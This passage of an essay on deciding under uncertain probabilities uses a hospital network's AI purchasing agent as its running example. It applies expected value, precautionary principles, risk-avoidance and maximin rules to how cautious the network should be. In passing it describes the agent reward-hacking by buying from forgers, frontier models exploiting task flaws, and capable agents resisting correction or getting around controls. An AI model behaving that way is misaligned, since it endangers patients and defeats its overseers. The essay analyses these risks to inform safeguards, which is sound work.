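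So the network could have a consistent probability that is worth very little. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the extreme example of a political scientist who is made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Nobody would think of acting on that number. Phillips-Robins's best reply is that human biases distort rules of thumb as well as probability estimates, and that people can improve an estimate as they learn more. The network has at least some evidence about *p*, from its audits and other companies' incidents, while the political scientist has almost none about Norway in 3000.

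### False precision and break-even analysis

An invented probability can still mislead by looking exact. A board that reads of an expected value of $6.6 million may forget that the figure depends on the safety team's guess. Break-even analysis avoids much of this problem. The analyst calculates the probability at which two options are equally good, and the board then has to judge only whether *p* is above or below that value.

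One of the network's experts might put *p* at 0.5 per cent and another at 3 per cent. Both figures lie between 0.22 and 5 per cent, so the experts can still agree on Moderate. The board can treat doubts about the size of the loss in the same way, because Moderate is better than Unrestricted whenever *p* times the loss exceeds 2.2 million dollars, and Strict is better than Moderate whenever that product exceeds 50 million dollars.

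Jones derives a break-even condition for spending on AI risk. To a close enough approximation, a country should spend something if

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1.

Here *ξ* (xi) is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years before the danger arrives, and *W* is the value of removing all of that risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. It would fall to 1 if the risk of extinction were a third of a per cent instead of 1 per cent. Someone who accepts the other inputs and thinks the risk is well above a third of a per cent can therefore support some spending without giving a specific probability.

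When the experts' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, break-even analysis identifies their disagreement but does not settle it. The board also has to compare the threshold with the mean of its belief. Asking whether *p* is *probably* above 0.22 per cent can give the wrong answer, as it did for the belief centred on 0.1 per cent. The threshold also depends on how much caution reduces the danger. If Moderate halved the danger instead of cutting it tenfold, it would be the best setting only for *p* between 0.4 and 1 per cent.

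### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The premise that the best choice has the highest expected value causes problems when losses have no upper limit. Suppose a stranger writes to the network and threatens to cause a loss of a billion billion dollars unless it pays him $5 million. Paying has the higher expected value if the chance that he is both willing and able to carry out the threat is greater than one in 200 billion. If the network replies that the chance is smaller, he can threaten a larger loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging. In a version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he gets the wallet by promising a thousand quadrillion happy days of life in return.

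Defenders usually answer that the probability should fall as the claim grows. Phillips-Robins notes that on some models, it falls so quickly that a larger claim has a lower expected value. For example, suppose that the benefits of health programmes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 lives, and that the typical error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. Under the usual rule for combining the bell curve with a claim, a claim to save 10 lives is worth 5 expected lives, a claim to save 100 is worth about 1, and a claim to save 1,000 is worth about 0.1. This protects the network from wild promises, but it depends on the bell curve, which gives huge effects almost no probability. The network would discount large claims less steeply if it thought that a few programmes have enormous effects.

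A simpler remedy is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. Phillips-Robins reports that the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. But Phillips-Robins uses a series of choices to show a problem with this remedy. A 0.99999 chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than saving one life for certain. A 0.99999² chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and so on. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. A person who ignores chances that small must at some step refuse an enormous increase in the number of lives saved because it lowers the probability of saving them by one part in 100,000.

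The defender can avoid this by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Near the limit, though, millions of extra lives add almost no value, so the defender also refuses one of the steps.

A more practical fault of a cutoff is that its effect depends on how people divide up the danger. The earlier list has 20 possible catastrophes, each with a yearly probability of one in 100,000. A cutoff of one in 10,000 would remove all of them, although their probabilities add up to one in 5,000, which is above the cutoff.

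The network's decision does not resemble a Pascal's mugging, because the loss is limited to $1 billion and the thresholds of 0.22 and 5 per cent are in the range of risks that people insure against.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) found that expected value can break down even without a Pascal's mugging. His dismal theorem combines a statistical fact with a common assumption about welfare.

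People who must estimate how variable something is should expect more extremes than their data suggest. Suppose economists know that a quantity follows a bell curve but have to estimate its spread from limited observations. The true spread may be larger than their estimate, and a larger spread makes extremes far more likely. When the economists average over the possible spreads, they get a distribution with a heavier tail than the bell curve's. More observations make this tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

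The welfare assumption is that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. Economists often assume that each halving of consumption (what people have to live on) makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The table compares a thin and a heavy tail for disasters of size *s*, which multiply consumption by e^(−*s*). Each contribution is the value of an extra dollar times the relative likelihood of the disaster. That likelihood is e^(−*s*²) for the thin tail and 1/*s*⁴ for the heavy one.

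| Size *s* | Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Contribution, thin tail | Contribution, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 7.4 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 14% | 55 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.0000003 | 35 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 485 million | almost 0 | 49,000 |

An economist can ignore disasters beyond a certain size with the thin tail, but with the heavy tail the worst disasters eventually contribute the most, and the total is infinite. A guaranteed extra dollar in the future would then be worth an unlimited sacrifice today. Weitzman calls this a "generalized precautionary principle" and derives it using expected-value reasoning.

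William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the assumption that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000), and no society behaves like that.

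Nordhaus also looked for sufficiently heavy tails in the economic disasters of 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In a simplified version of the theorem, the infinity appears only if people's aversion to risk, which Weitzman sets at 2, is at least one more than a number that measures how quickly the tail shrinks. That number was about 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for the very worst, so an aversion of 2 is too low to produce the infinity. This is reassuring about wars and depressions, but less so about disasters larger than any in the sample, which are the ones that concern Weitzman.

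Nordhaus also argues that a terrible outcome affects a decision only if the available choices change its probability. For the hospital network, an earthquake that is equally likely at all three settings doesn't affect the choice between them, however much damage it would do.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agrees that real societies would not pay everything they have, and that the infinity is easy to remove by limiting the worst loss or cutting off the tail. He objects that the answer then depends on where the limit is set, and nobody knows where to set it. The same is true of the purchasing agent, even though its loss is finite. In the table, the lowest possible *p* stays at 0.01 per cent and only the highest changes.

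| Highest *p* the team considers possible | Mean of its belief | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.215% | Unrestricted |
| 10% | 1.45% | Moderate |
| 50% | 5.9% | Strict |

The choice of setting therefore depends on the part of the belief for which the team has the least evidence. Defenders of expected value can reply that anyone who applies a worst-case rule must also decide which cases are possible, and that their own method at least makes the assumption explicit. Weitzman would keep cost-benefit analysis, but he wants economists to try many assumptions about the extremes and to tell policymakers plainly when the results disagree. Phillips-Robins would also require a convincing argument in words for any policy that rests on a very small probability of a very large loss. The hospital network's board should accordingly see all three rows of the table, with the safety team's reasons for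 thinking that *p* could or could not be as high as 50 per cent.

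## The precautionary argument

In the table for the hospital network's board, the best setting changed with the highest value of *p* that the safety team considers possible. People who favour precaution see this as a reason to stop deciding by expected value. They argue that if nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster well, the network should first make sure that the disaster does not happen, and only then ask how much money it can save. The precautionary principle makes this a rule, but its supporters disagree about what the rule requires.

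### What the different versions demand

The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from environmental law. At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts this with a stronger statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998. The Wingspread statement covers any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

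Under the Rio version, the network's managers could not refuse to act just because nobody has proved that the purchasing agent will buy from forgers, but they could still decide that Moderate is not worth the 2 million dollars a year it costs. Under the Wingspread version, the company that sells the agent would have to prove that Unrestricted is safe. By the rule of three, it would need about 1,350 independent, clean network-years just to show that *p* is below 0.22 per cent, the value at which Unrestricted and Moderate tie. The seller would not have that much data, so it would fail even if the agent were perfectly safe.

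In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the principle as sensible and almost too obvious to dispute. He thinks they are still worth stating because some people demand certainty before they will spend anything. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. For the network, weak evidence of danger might justify more testing, stronger evidence a warning to its hospitals, and still stronger evidence a tighter setting.

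The philosopher Neil Manson described a far more demanding rule, the catastrophe principle. If an activity could lead to a catastrophe, the principle requires people to take the measure that would prevent it, however unlikely the catastrophe is. The network would have to choose Strict even if *p* were one in a trillion. Manson rejected this principle because one can always imagine a way for the preventive measure itself to lead to a catastrophe.

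Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, tried to find a version between these extremes. His core precautionary principle tells people to choose the option whose worst case is best, which is the maximin rule, but only when four conditions hold. He adapted them from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or their knowledge of them is extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the safe option guarantees.
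3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Sunstein also proposed his own rule in 2006, the catastrophic-harm principle. Under it, regulators should give special attention to catastrophes, even improbable ones, and consider paying extra for protection, as people do when they buy insurance. Unlike Manson's catastrophe principle, it requires regulators to count what the protection costs and what new dangers it creates.

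| Version | When it applies | What the network would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible threats | Stop treating lack of proof as a reason to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Take precautions unless the seller proves the agent safe |
| Catastrophe principle | Any possible catastrophe | Choose Strict, whatever it costs |
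| Gardiner's core principle | All four conditions hold | Choose the setting with the best worst case, which is Strict |
| Catastrophic-harm principle | Possible catastrophes | Give the catastrophe extra weight, and count the costs and dangers of caution |

### Gardiner's conditions and the purchasing agent

The network's estimate of *p* is about as poorly supported as a probability estimate can be. Defenders of expected value can reply that the safety team judged how likely each part of its range was, but the team had little evidence for that judgement. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, recommends cost-benefit analysis where the evidence is clear and precaution where it is unclear. By that standard, the catastrophic hack calls for precaution, while ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for false quotes and torn gloves because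 the network's auditors can count them.

The outcome is also unacceptable, since patients would be hurt, and it remains possible at both Unrestricted and Moderate. Gardiner's principle makes sense only if the safe option is acceptable too, and Strict is, because it still earns 3 million dollars a year. Most reward hacking, such as lying about the price of soda, would not be harmful enough to need a special rule for catastrophes.

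Hopster notes that nearly all supporters of precaution require a threat to be realistic, since otherwise any imagined threat could stop any project. His example of an unrealistic threat is that 5G networks damage people's health, a fear with no credible scientific basis. He accepts that people need less evidence to act against a graver danger, but the evidence must still meet a minimum standard. The threat of forged certificates meets it, because an agent rewarded for savings has an ordinary reason to buy from a forger, and frontier models have already exploited flaws in their tasks during testing.

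The remaining condition is the one about small gains. In a year without a catastrophe, the network gives up 5 million dollars by choosing Strict over Moderate, and 7 million by choosing it over Unrestricted. If a nurse costs 100,000 dollars a year, 5 million pays for 50 nurses. A rich network with full staffing might care little about that, but a network that closes wards for lack of nurses cannot honestly claim the same.

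The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reading of this condition, by Aldred, on which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. If the network held that no amount of money could make up for injured patients, the condition would be met however large the savings. But the 50 nurses prevent injuries too. If the savings would pay for patients' care, patients could be injured under either choice, and Aldred's reading would no longer favour Strict.

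Whether Gardiner's principle applies therefore depends on how much performance the safe option gives up. If engineers improved Strict until it earned 7.5 million dollars a year, Moderate would earn the network only half a million more, and most boards would consider that gain small. Caution sometimes improves a planner's work, in which case the safe option gives up no performance. Research that lowers the alignment tax would make the principle apply to more planners.

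Even where the principle applies, it is a crude guide to how conservative a planner should be. The Moderate setting makes the catastrophe ten times rarer but still possible, and the reduction doesn't count under maximin, which ranks options only by their worst outcomes. A network that followed Gardiner could therefore justify Strict but would have no reason to choose Moderate.

### Two reasons to stress the worst case

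In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two attitudes that can lead people to concentrate on bad outcomes, ambiguity-aversion and risk-avoidance. Ambiguity-averse people cannot assign a sharp probability, so they decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. Risk-avoidant people give bad outcomes more weight even when they know the probabilities exactly.

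Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives a formula for risk-avoidance. For a gamble with two outcomes, it is

value = worse outcome + *r*(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r* leaves the probability unchanged, the formula gives the expected value. A risk-avoidant person might use the square of the probability. A coin flip that pays 10 dollars or nothing is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.50 dollars, so this person would rather have 4 dollars for certain than take the flip, although the flip pays 5 dollars on average. Squaring the probability is like imagining that the gamble is played twice and only the worse result is kept.

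If the network imagined two versions of each year and kept the worse one, the catastrophe would come up about twice as often, so both thresholds would halve. Moderate would become the best setting at a *p* of 0.11 per cent instead of 0.22, and Strict at 2.5 per cent instead of 5. Unlike maximin, Buchak's formula still gives weight to good outcomes, so large enough savings can make up for some extra danger.

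Buchak points out that attitudes to risk matter less when people repeat a gamble many times. A hundred of the coin flips would almost certainly pay close to 500 dollars in total, so even the cautious person would prefer them to a hundred payments of 4 dollars. This doesn't apply to the network, because a *p* of 0.2 per cent means one catastrophe every 500 years on average, and the network would have to run for thousands of years before its losses came close to the expected average.

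She also argues that when people choose for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know, they should give bad outcomes as much weight as the most cautious reasonable person would. She applies this to future generations, who will live with the effects of today's climate policy. Patients are in a similar position if nobody has asked them how much danger they would accept to save their hospital money.

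The two foundations would lead to different choices if researchers somehow established that *p* is exactly 0.2 per cent. A manager whose only reason for caution was the missing probability would choose Unrestricted, which has a slightly higher expected value than Moderate. A manager who used Buchak's formula with the square would choose Moderate, valuing it at about 7.6 million dollars and Unrestricted at about 6.0 million.

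Buchak thinks risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that the principle's supporters care about. This seems right for the hospital, since forged gloves hurt patients just as much when the odds are known. But squaring the probability moves the thresholds only by a factor of two, while the safety team's range for *p* covers a factor of a thousand. At the team's mean of 1.45 per cent, Moderate is the best choice under both Buchak's formula and expected value. A manager who acted as if *p* were 10 per cent would choose Strict. Risk-avoidance gives the better reason for caution about reward hacking, but how cautious to be depends mostly on how the network treats a probability it does not know.

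### The argument for a cap on optimisation

Some researchers think that ignorance about reward hacking justifies a general limit on how hard developers optimise AI systems. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for such a limit in five steps.

Maier and colleagues begin with the gap between a model and its training objective. Training never produces a model that satisfies its objective perfectly, because the model has limited capacity, the data are limited and the search for the best model stops early. The objective is also never exactly what the developers want. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on the size of the largest errors. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme successes, optimisation stays useful, but if they are more common, it becomes useless and may then do harm. Developers cannot tell in advance which case they are in or where the harm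 begins, because they cannot write down their true goal as a formula. The harm may also be irreversible, because a capable agent has reasons to resist any correction that may stop it from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as restricting the model's capacity or stopping training early to leave a safety margin.

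The premise that training and objectives are imperfect is hard to dispute, but it proves little by itself. A model that mislabels one photograph in a million does not satisfy its objective perfectly, yet nobody would expect that alone to cause a disaster. The conclusion follows only if the errors are large and optimisation selects for them.

Maier and colleagues base this on theorems about tails by El-Mhamdi and his co-authors. They call the harmful case a "plausible default" because errors can grow in every direction that the objective leaves out. They acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Optimisation can also do harm when the errors have a light tail, so the tail alone does not determine whether harm occurs. The harmful case is certainly possible, but how common it is remains an open question.

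The claim that nobody can locate the harmful point in advance is too strong for ordinary declines in quality, because people can measure a goal that they cannot write as a formula. The hospital's auditors can find out whether savings were real, and researchers with an answer key can see where accuracy starts to fall. But both methods measure results, and a catastrophe that happens once in 500 years will probably not be among them. The claim therefore holds for the harm that worries Maier and colleagues most.

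Uncertainty about where the danger begins also makes the cap hard to set, because the developer cannot know whether a given cap is on the safe side or how large a safety margin it leaves. If the network's cap took the form of a minimum for τ, the penalty on distance from familiar behaviour, someone would still have to choose that minimum. The developer could cap optimisation at a level that has a long, clean record, but such a record is weak evidence about rare events.

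Maier and colleagues also assume that agents will tend to resist correction, and they cite philosophers who dispute this. The incidents at OpenAI make it more plausible that agents will get around controls, though those agents were in a hacking test with reduced safeguards. Finally, the paper does not estimate the benefits lost to a cap, so it does not address Gardiner's condition about small gains. If extreme successes were more common than extreme errors, a cap would give up large benefits for no protection.

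They argue that developers should not increase optimisation further because they cannot show that doing so is safe, which is in effect a version of the Wingspread rule. This is a good reason for developers to justify each increase and look for harm afterwards, but it does not establish that a fixed cap would work better than such checks.

### Caution also has victims

The most common objection to strong precaution is that it forbids everything. Sunstein calls the strong principle "literally paralyzing" because doing nothing is dangerous too. Long safety trials protect patients from bad medicines but also delay good ones for patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001, the US government was considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over 200 million dollars a year and saved from five to more than a hundred lives.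 The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic.

The hospital network could face the same problem. If an epidemic emptied the approved suppliers' warehouses, an agent at Strict could not order from anyone else, and nurses would have to work without gloves. A principle that forbids any possible threat to health would forbid Strict as well as Unrestricted.

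Sunstein attributes the principle's appeal to habits of thought that make people neglect one side of the comparison. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they notice the harm a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it. They also tend to consider one danger at a time. The network's patients would be furious about counterfeit gloves but would probably never hear about a nurse the network could not afford to hire.

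Hopster answers by requiring proportionality, a condition he takes from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A precaution must not be worse than the danger it addresses, and its side effects should be as small as possible. Gardiner's conditions also prevent the contradiction. If Strict could leave whole hospitals without supplies, it would no longer guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the principle would not support choosing it.

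These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but they leave people without guidance when every option is dangerous. The network would do better to change its options, for example by keeping the agent at Strict and letting a senior buyer approve new suppliers during a shortage. That would remove most of the danger of running out without giving the agent broad discretion.

### Peterson's incoherence theorem

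The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He argued that the precautionary principle cannot serve as a rule for choosing actions because it contradicts other requirements that a reasonable person would accept. Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out Peterson's theorem and replies to it in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

Peterson states the principle in a form so weak that he expects every supporter to accept it. If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, people should prefer the other act, provided that the catastrophes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely. He adds two standard requirements, that people must be able to rank all acts consistently and that they must not prefer one act to another that turns out at least as well whatever happens. Finally, he requires that if an act's ordinary prospects get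 worse, some real reduction in the probability of catastrophe would exactly make up for it.

Two purchasing agents illustrate the conflict. The Bold agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise earns a great deal. The Careful agent has a 1 per cent chance and earns less. According to the trade-off requirement, the Careful agent's earnings can be set so that the two agents are equally good. But if 2 per cent is sufficiently more than 1 per cent, the precautionary principle ranks the Careful agent higher however little it earns, which contradicts their being equally good.

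Boyer-Kassem replies that the trade-off requirement begs the question. Supporters of precaution believe that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit makes up for them, and Peterson's requirement assumes the opposite. Boyer-Kassem also points out that the theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many supporters want the principle for dangers that nobody has identified. When manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons, for example, nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome. Finally, he objects that Peterson's version misstates the principle by comparing only the most likely catastrophe of each act.

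Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict remains under much weaker assumptions. He drops the requirement that people can rank all acts, and allows some probabilities and some values to be incomparable. Instead of exact trade-offs, he assumes only that in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes, one act is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe but is still an acceptable choice. The precautionary principle contradicts this assumption because it rules out the riskier act in every such pair. In response to the point about unlisted dangers, Stewart doubts that anyone can apply the principle without at least a provisional description of the outcomes.

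The proof is so short because its premises contradict each other. The first is that people may sometimes accept a notably higher chance of catastrophe, and the second is that they never may. Someone who firmly holds the second can consistently reject the first, but few people could live by the second. If the network keeps an old ward open when a new building would be much less likely to burn down with patients inside, it has already accepted a notably higher chance of catastrophe.

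Gardiner may be able to answer this objection. He applies precaution only where people care little about the extra gains, and they presumably care a lot about gains that make a higher chance of catastrophe acceptable. This answer limits his principle to fewer cases, which Stewart thinks its supporters will have to accept.

Stewart generalises another of Peterson's theorems, about a stronger version of the principle that treats two acts as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to lead to some catastrophe. Suppose two suppliers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster caused by the first would probably kill ten people, and one caused by the second would probably kill a thousand. The stronger version treats the suppliers as equally acceptable, although the first is clearly better. Supporters can easily avoid this problem by distinguishing worse catastrophes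 from lesser ones.

### Absolute priority for avoiding catastrophe

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have proposed a precautionary rule that gives consistent rankings by allowing no trade-offs. Under this rule, people should choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and compare expected values only if options tie. Philosophers call such a rule lexical because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

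Under this rule, the network must choose Strict whenever *p* is above zero. Stefánsson gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider at the physics laboratory CERN, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They were almost certainly wrong, but nobody could be completely sure, so under the lexical rule no scientific benefit could have justified the experiment.

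Stefánsson argues that the obvious repair, ignoring probabilities below a cutoff, leads to one of three problems wherever the cutoff is set. If the cutoff is sharp, trivial differences have enormous consequences. With a cutoff of 0.1 per cent, the network could use Unrestricted if its experts put *p* at 0.099 per cent but would have to give it up if they put *p* at 0.101 per cent, even if that setting earned 10 billion dollars a year. Expected value also has thresholds, but two settings are worth almost the same near a threshold, so a small error there loses little expected value.

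A vague cutoff leads the network to cycle between settings. Suppose engineers can move the agent from Strict to a free setting in 100 small steps. Each step adds 70,000 dollars to yearly earnings and 0.02 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. If the cutoff is vague, no single step turns a negligible danger into a serious one, so the network should take each step for the money. After 100 steps it earns 7 million dollars more a year and has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe every year. If that is clearly above the cutoff, the rule requires the network to return to Strict, where the first step will look attractive again. The network could escape the cycle by declaring that neither option is permissible in borderline cases, but then it would have no permissible setting.

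The same problem affects the definition of a catastrophe. If a loss of 1,000 million dollars is catastrophic, the network still has to classify a loss of 999 million as catastrophic or not. Stefánsson grants that human extinction may be different, because almost going extinct is arguably not a slightly milder form of going extinct. The cutoff for probabilities is still a problem in that case.

He does not conclude that people should never use lexical rules. When probabilities are very unclear and a catastrophe is possible, following such a rule may work better in practice than attempting an exact calculation. For the network, this supports a simple rule of thumb, such as never letting the agent approve a new drug supplier. The circle of small steps is a good reason to compare each new setting with the original one, not just with last month's.

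### Trade-offs first, precaution second

Stewart suggests combining the two ways of thinking in the opposite order. The network would first keep only the settings that have the highest expected value for at least one value of *p* that its evidence permits. From these, it would choose the setting that does best under the least favourable permitted value of *p*.

If the evidence is consistent with any *p* from 0.01 to 10 per cent, all three settings pass the first stage. The least favourable value is 10 per cent, where Strict does best, so the network chooses Strict. If better evidence ruled out any *p* above 1 per cent, Strict would fail the first stage, because it has the highest expected value only when *p* is above 5 per cent. The least favourable value would then be 1 per cent, where Moderate does better than Unrestricted, so the network would choose Moderate.

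This rule is attractive because nobody can use it to impose a precaution that no credible estimate supports. Stewart acknowledges that committed supporters of precaution may prefer to put avoiding catastrophe first, and that other people will reject any fixed order. They might accept some loss on the trade-offs for a huge gain in safety, and some loss of safety for a huge gain in savings.

In the purchasing agent's case, the first stage does not change the result. Unrestricted and Moderate both do worse as *p* rises, and Strict stays the same, so the least favourable *p* is always the highest one permitted. On its own, the second stage would pick the setting that does best at that *p*, which always passes the first stage. The network still has to decide whether its evidence permits a *p* of 10 per cent.

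## Choosing a degree of caution when the probabilities are unknown

Suppose the hospital network's board accepts that *p* could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent and will not say which values are more likely. It then has no mean to use in an expected-value calculation, but it can still work out what each setting would be worth, in millions of dollars a year, at each end of the range.

| Setting | Value if *p* is 0.01% | Value if *p* is 10% |
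|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 9.9 | −90 |
| Moderate | 7.99 | −2 |
| Strict | 3 | 3 |

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing from a table like this without probabilities for its columns.

### Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule

Under maximin, the board chooses the setting with the highest worst-case value, which is Strict at 3 million dollars. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls this rule "intentionally ultra-conservative" and attributes its main rival, minimax regret, to a 1951 paper by Savage.

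The regret of a setting is how far it falls short of the best setting available at the same *p*:

regret at *p* = value of the best setting at *p* − value of this setting at *p*.

Under minimax regret, the board chooses the setting whose largest regret is smallest.

| Setting | Regret if *p* is 0.01% | Regret if *p* is 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0 | 93 | 93 |
| Moderate | 1.91 | 5 | 5 |
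| Strict | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |

Values of *p* between the two ends never produce a larger regret than the ends do, so the board chooses Moderate. Whatever *p* turns out to be, the board will do at most 5 million dollars a year worse than if it had known *p*.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule in 1951 that also takes account of the best case. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, it gives each option the score

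*w* × worst value + (1 − *w*) × best value,

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses the chooser's caution. The scores are 9.9 − 99.9*w* for Unrestricted, 7.99 − 9.99*w* for Moderate and 3 for Strict. Unrestricted has the highest score when *w* is below about 0.02, Moderate from there to about 0.5, and Strict above that. Hurwicz's rule is the same as maximin when *w* is 1.

In this example, choosing *w* has the same effect as choosing *p*. Each setting's value falls linearly as *p* rises, so a *w* of 0.25 gives the same scores as an expected-value calculation with a *p* of about 2.5 per cent. A defender of expected value could say that a board that agrees on a weight has estimated *p* after all. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, answers this kind of argument with the example of his two Labradors. One could infer probabilities from the dogs'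 choices, but this does not mean that they have good evidence about strangers and traffic. Likewise, the board's weight may correspond to a probability that no evidence supports.

### Bad probabilities and bad outcomes

So far, we have treated a high value of *p* as the worst case. The board could instead apply maximin to the possible outcomes of a single year, ignoring their probabilities. The worst outcome at Unrestricted is a net loss of 990 million dollars, from a catastrophe in a year when the agent also earns 10 million. The worst outcome at Moderate is a net loss of 992 million, and at Strict it is a gain of 3 million.

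Strict still comes first, but Moderate now comes last, because its lost earnings make its worst outcome worse and its tenfold cut in the danger is not counted. If Strict were unavailable, the board would have to choose Unrestricted and accept ten times the danger of Moderate to make the worst outcome 2 million dollars better, which few people who fear a catastrophe would want.

Minimax regret also gives Moderate almost no credit for being safer than Unrestricted. If every hack that would happen at Moderate would also happen at Unrestricted, the largest regrets over bare outcomes are $998 million for Unrestricted, $995 million for Moderate and $7 million for Strict.

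*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) shows how these versions are related. It describes rules that evaluate each option under the least favourable probability distribution that the decision maker considers feasible. If only one distribution is feasible, the rules give the ordinary expected-value choice. If every distribution is feasible, only each option's worst outcome counts. The network's range from 0.01 to 10 per cent is between these extremes, as is the pessimistic agent that considers only its most probable world-models.

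### A wider range or a longer menu

The table shows what happens when the lowest possible *p* stays at 0.01 per cent and the highest changes.

| Highest possible *p* | Maximin | Minimax regret | Hurwicz's rule with *w* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 10% | Strict | Moderate | Moderate |
| 12% | Strict | Strict | Moderate |
| 50% | Strict | Strict | Strict |

All three rules lead to Strict if the top of the range for *p* is high enough, which means 5 per cent for maximin, about 11.9 per cent for minimax regret and about 20 per cent for Hurwicz's rule with this weight. The board's original choice of Moderate under minimax regret is therefore fragile, because raising the top of the range from 10 to 12 per cent would change the decision.

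The bottom of the range also matters under minimax regret. If an audit ruled out every *p* below 0.5 per cent, Strict's largest regret would fall from 6.9 to 4.5 million dollars while Moderate's would stay at 5 million, so a board using this rule would switch to Strict. No evidence about the bottom of the range could change a board's choice under maximin.

Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose the seller withdraws Unrestricted, which the board was not going to choose. The best available value at a *p* of 0.01 per cent falls from 9.9 to 7.99 million dollars, so Strict's largest regret falls to 4.99 million. Moderate's is still 5 million, so the board should now choose Strict, by a margin of 10,000 dollars. A seller who would rather sell Moderate could reverse the decision by offering Unrestricted again.

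The margin is so small because, in a choice between two options, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming the true value is the midpoint of the range. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows this for a comparison of a status quo with a proposed policy. The midpoint of the network's range is 5.005 per cent, just above the 5 per cent at which Moderate and Strict tie.

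It is hard to see why removing a setting nobody wanted should affect whether Moderate is better than Strict, though one can defend this dependence on the menu because losing an option changes what the board could have had. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule avoid the problem because they score each setting separately.

Adding a good option can bring the rules closer to agreement. Suppose engineers build a fourth setting, in which a person approves every new supplier. It earns 6 million dollars a year, and its yearly probability of catastrophe is *p*/100. Its value never falls below 5 million dollars in the range, so it beats Strict at every *p*. It has the best worst case, the smallest maximum regret (3.9 million dollars), and the highest Hurwicz score whenever *w* is above about 0.22. The board would gain more from adding this setting than from deciding which rule is correct.

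### An AI that may be friend or foe

In these calculations, the board doesn't know how often the agent will go wrong. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI is trying to help or to do harm. The AI decides which patients to treat, and the designer's payoff is the number of treated patients who benefit minus the number who are harmed. The designer knows what share of each broad group of patients would benefit, but not which individuals.

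The designer uses Hurwicz's rule to combine a best-case payoff and a worst-case payoff. In the best case, the AI shares the designer's goal and its data contain the most helpful patterns allowed by what the designer knows. In the worst case, the AI has the opposite goal and the patterns help it do damage.

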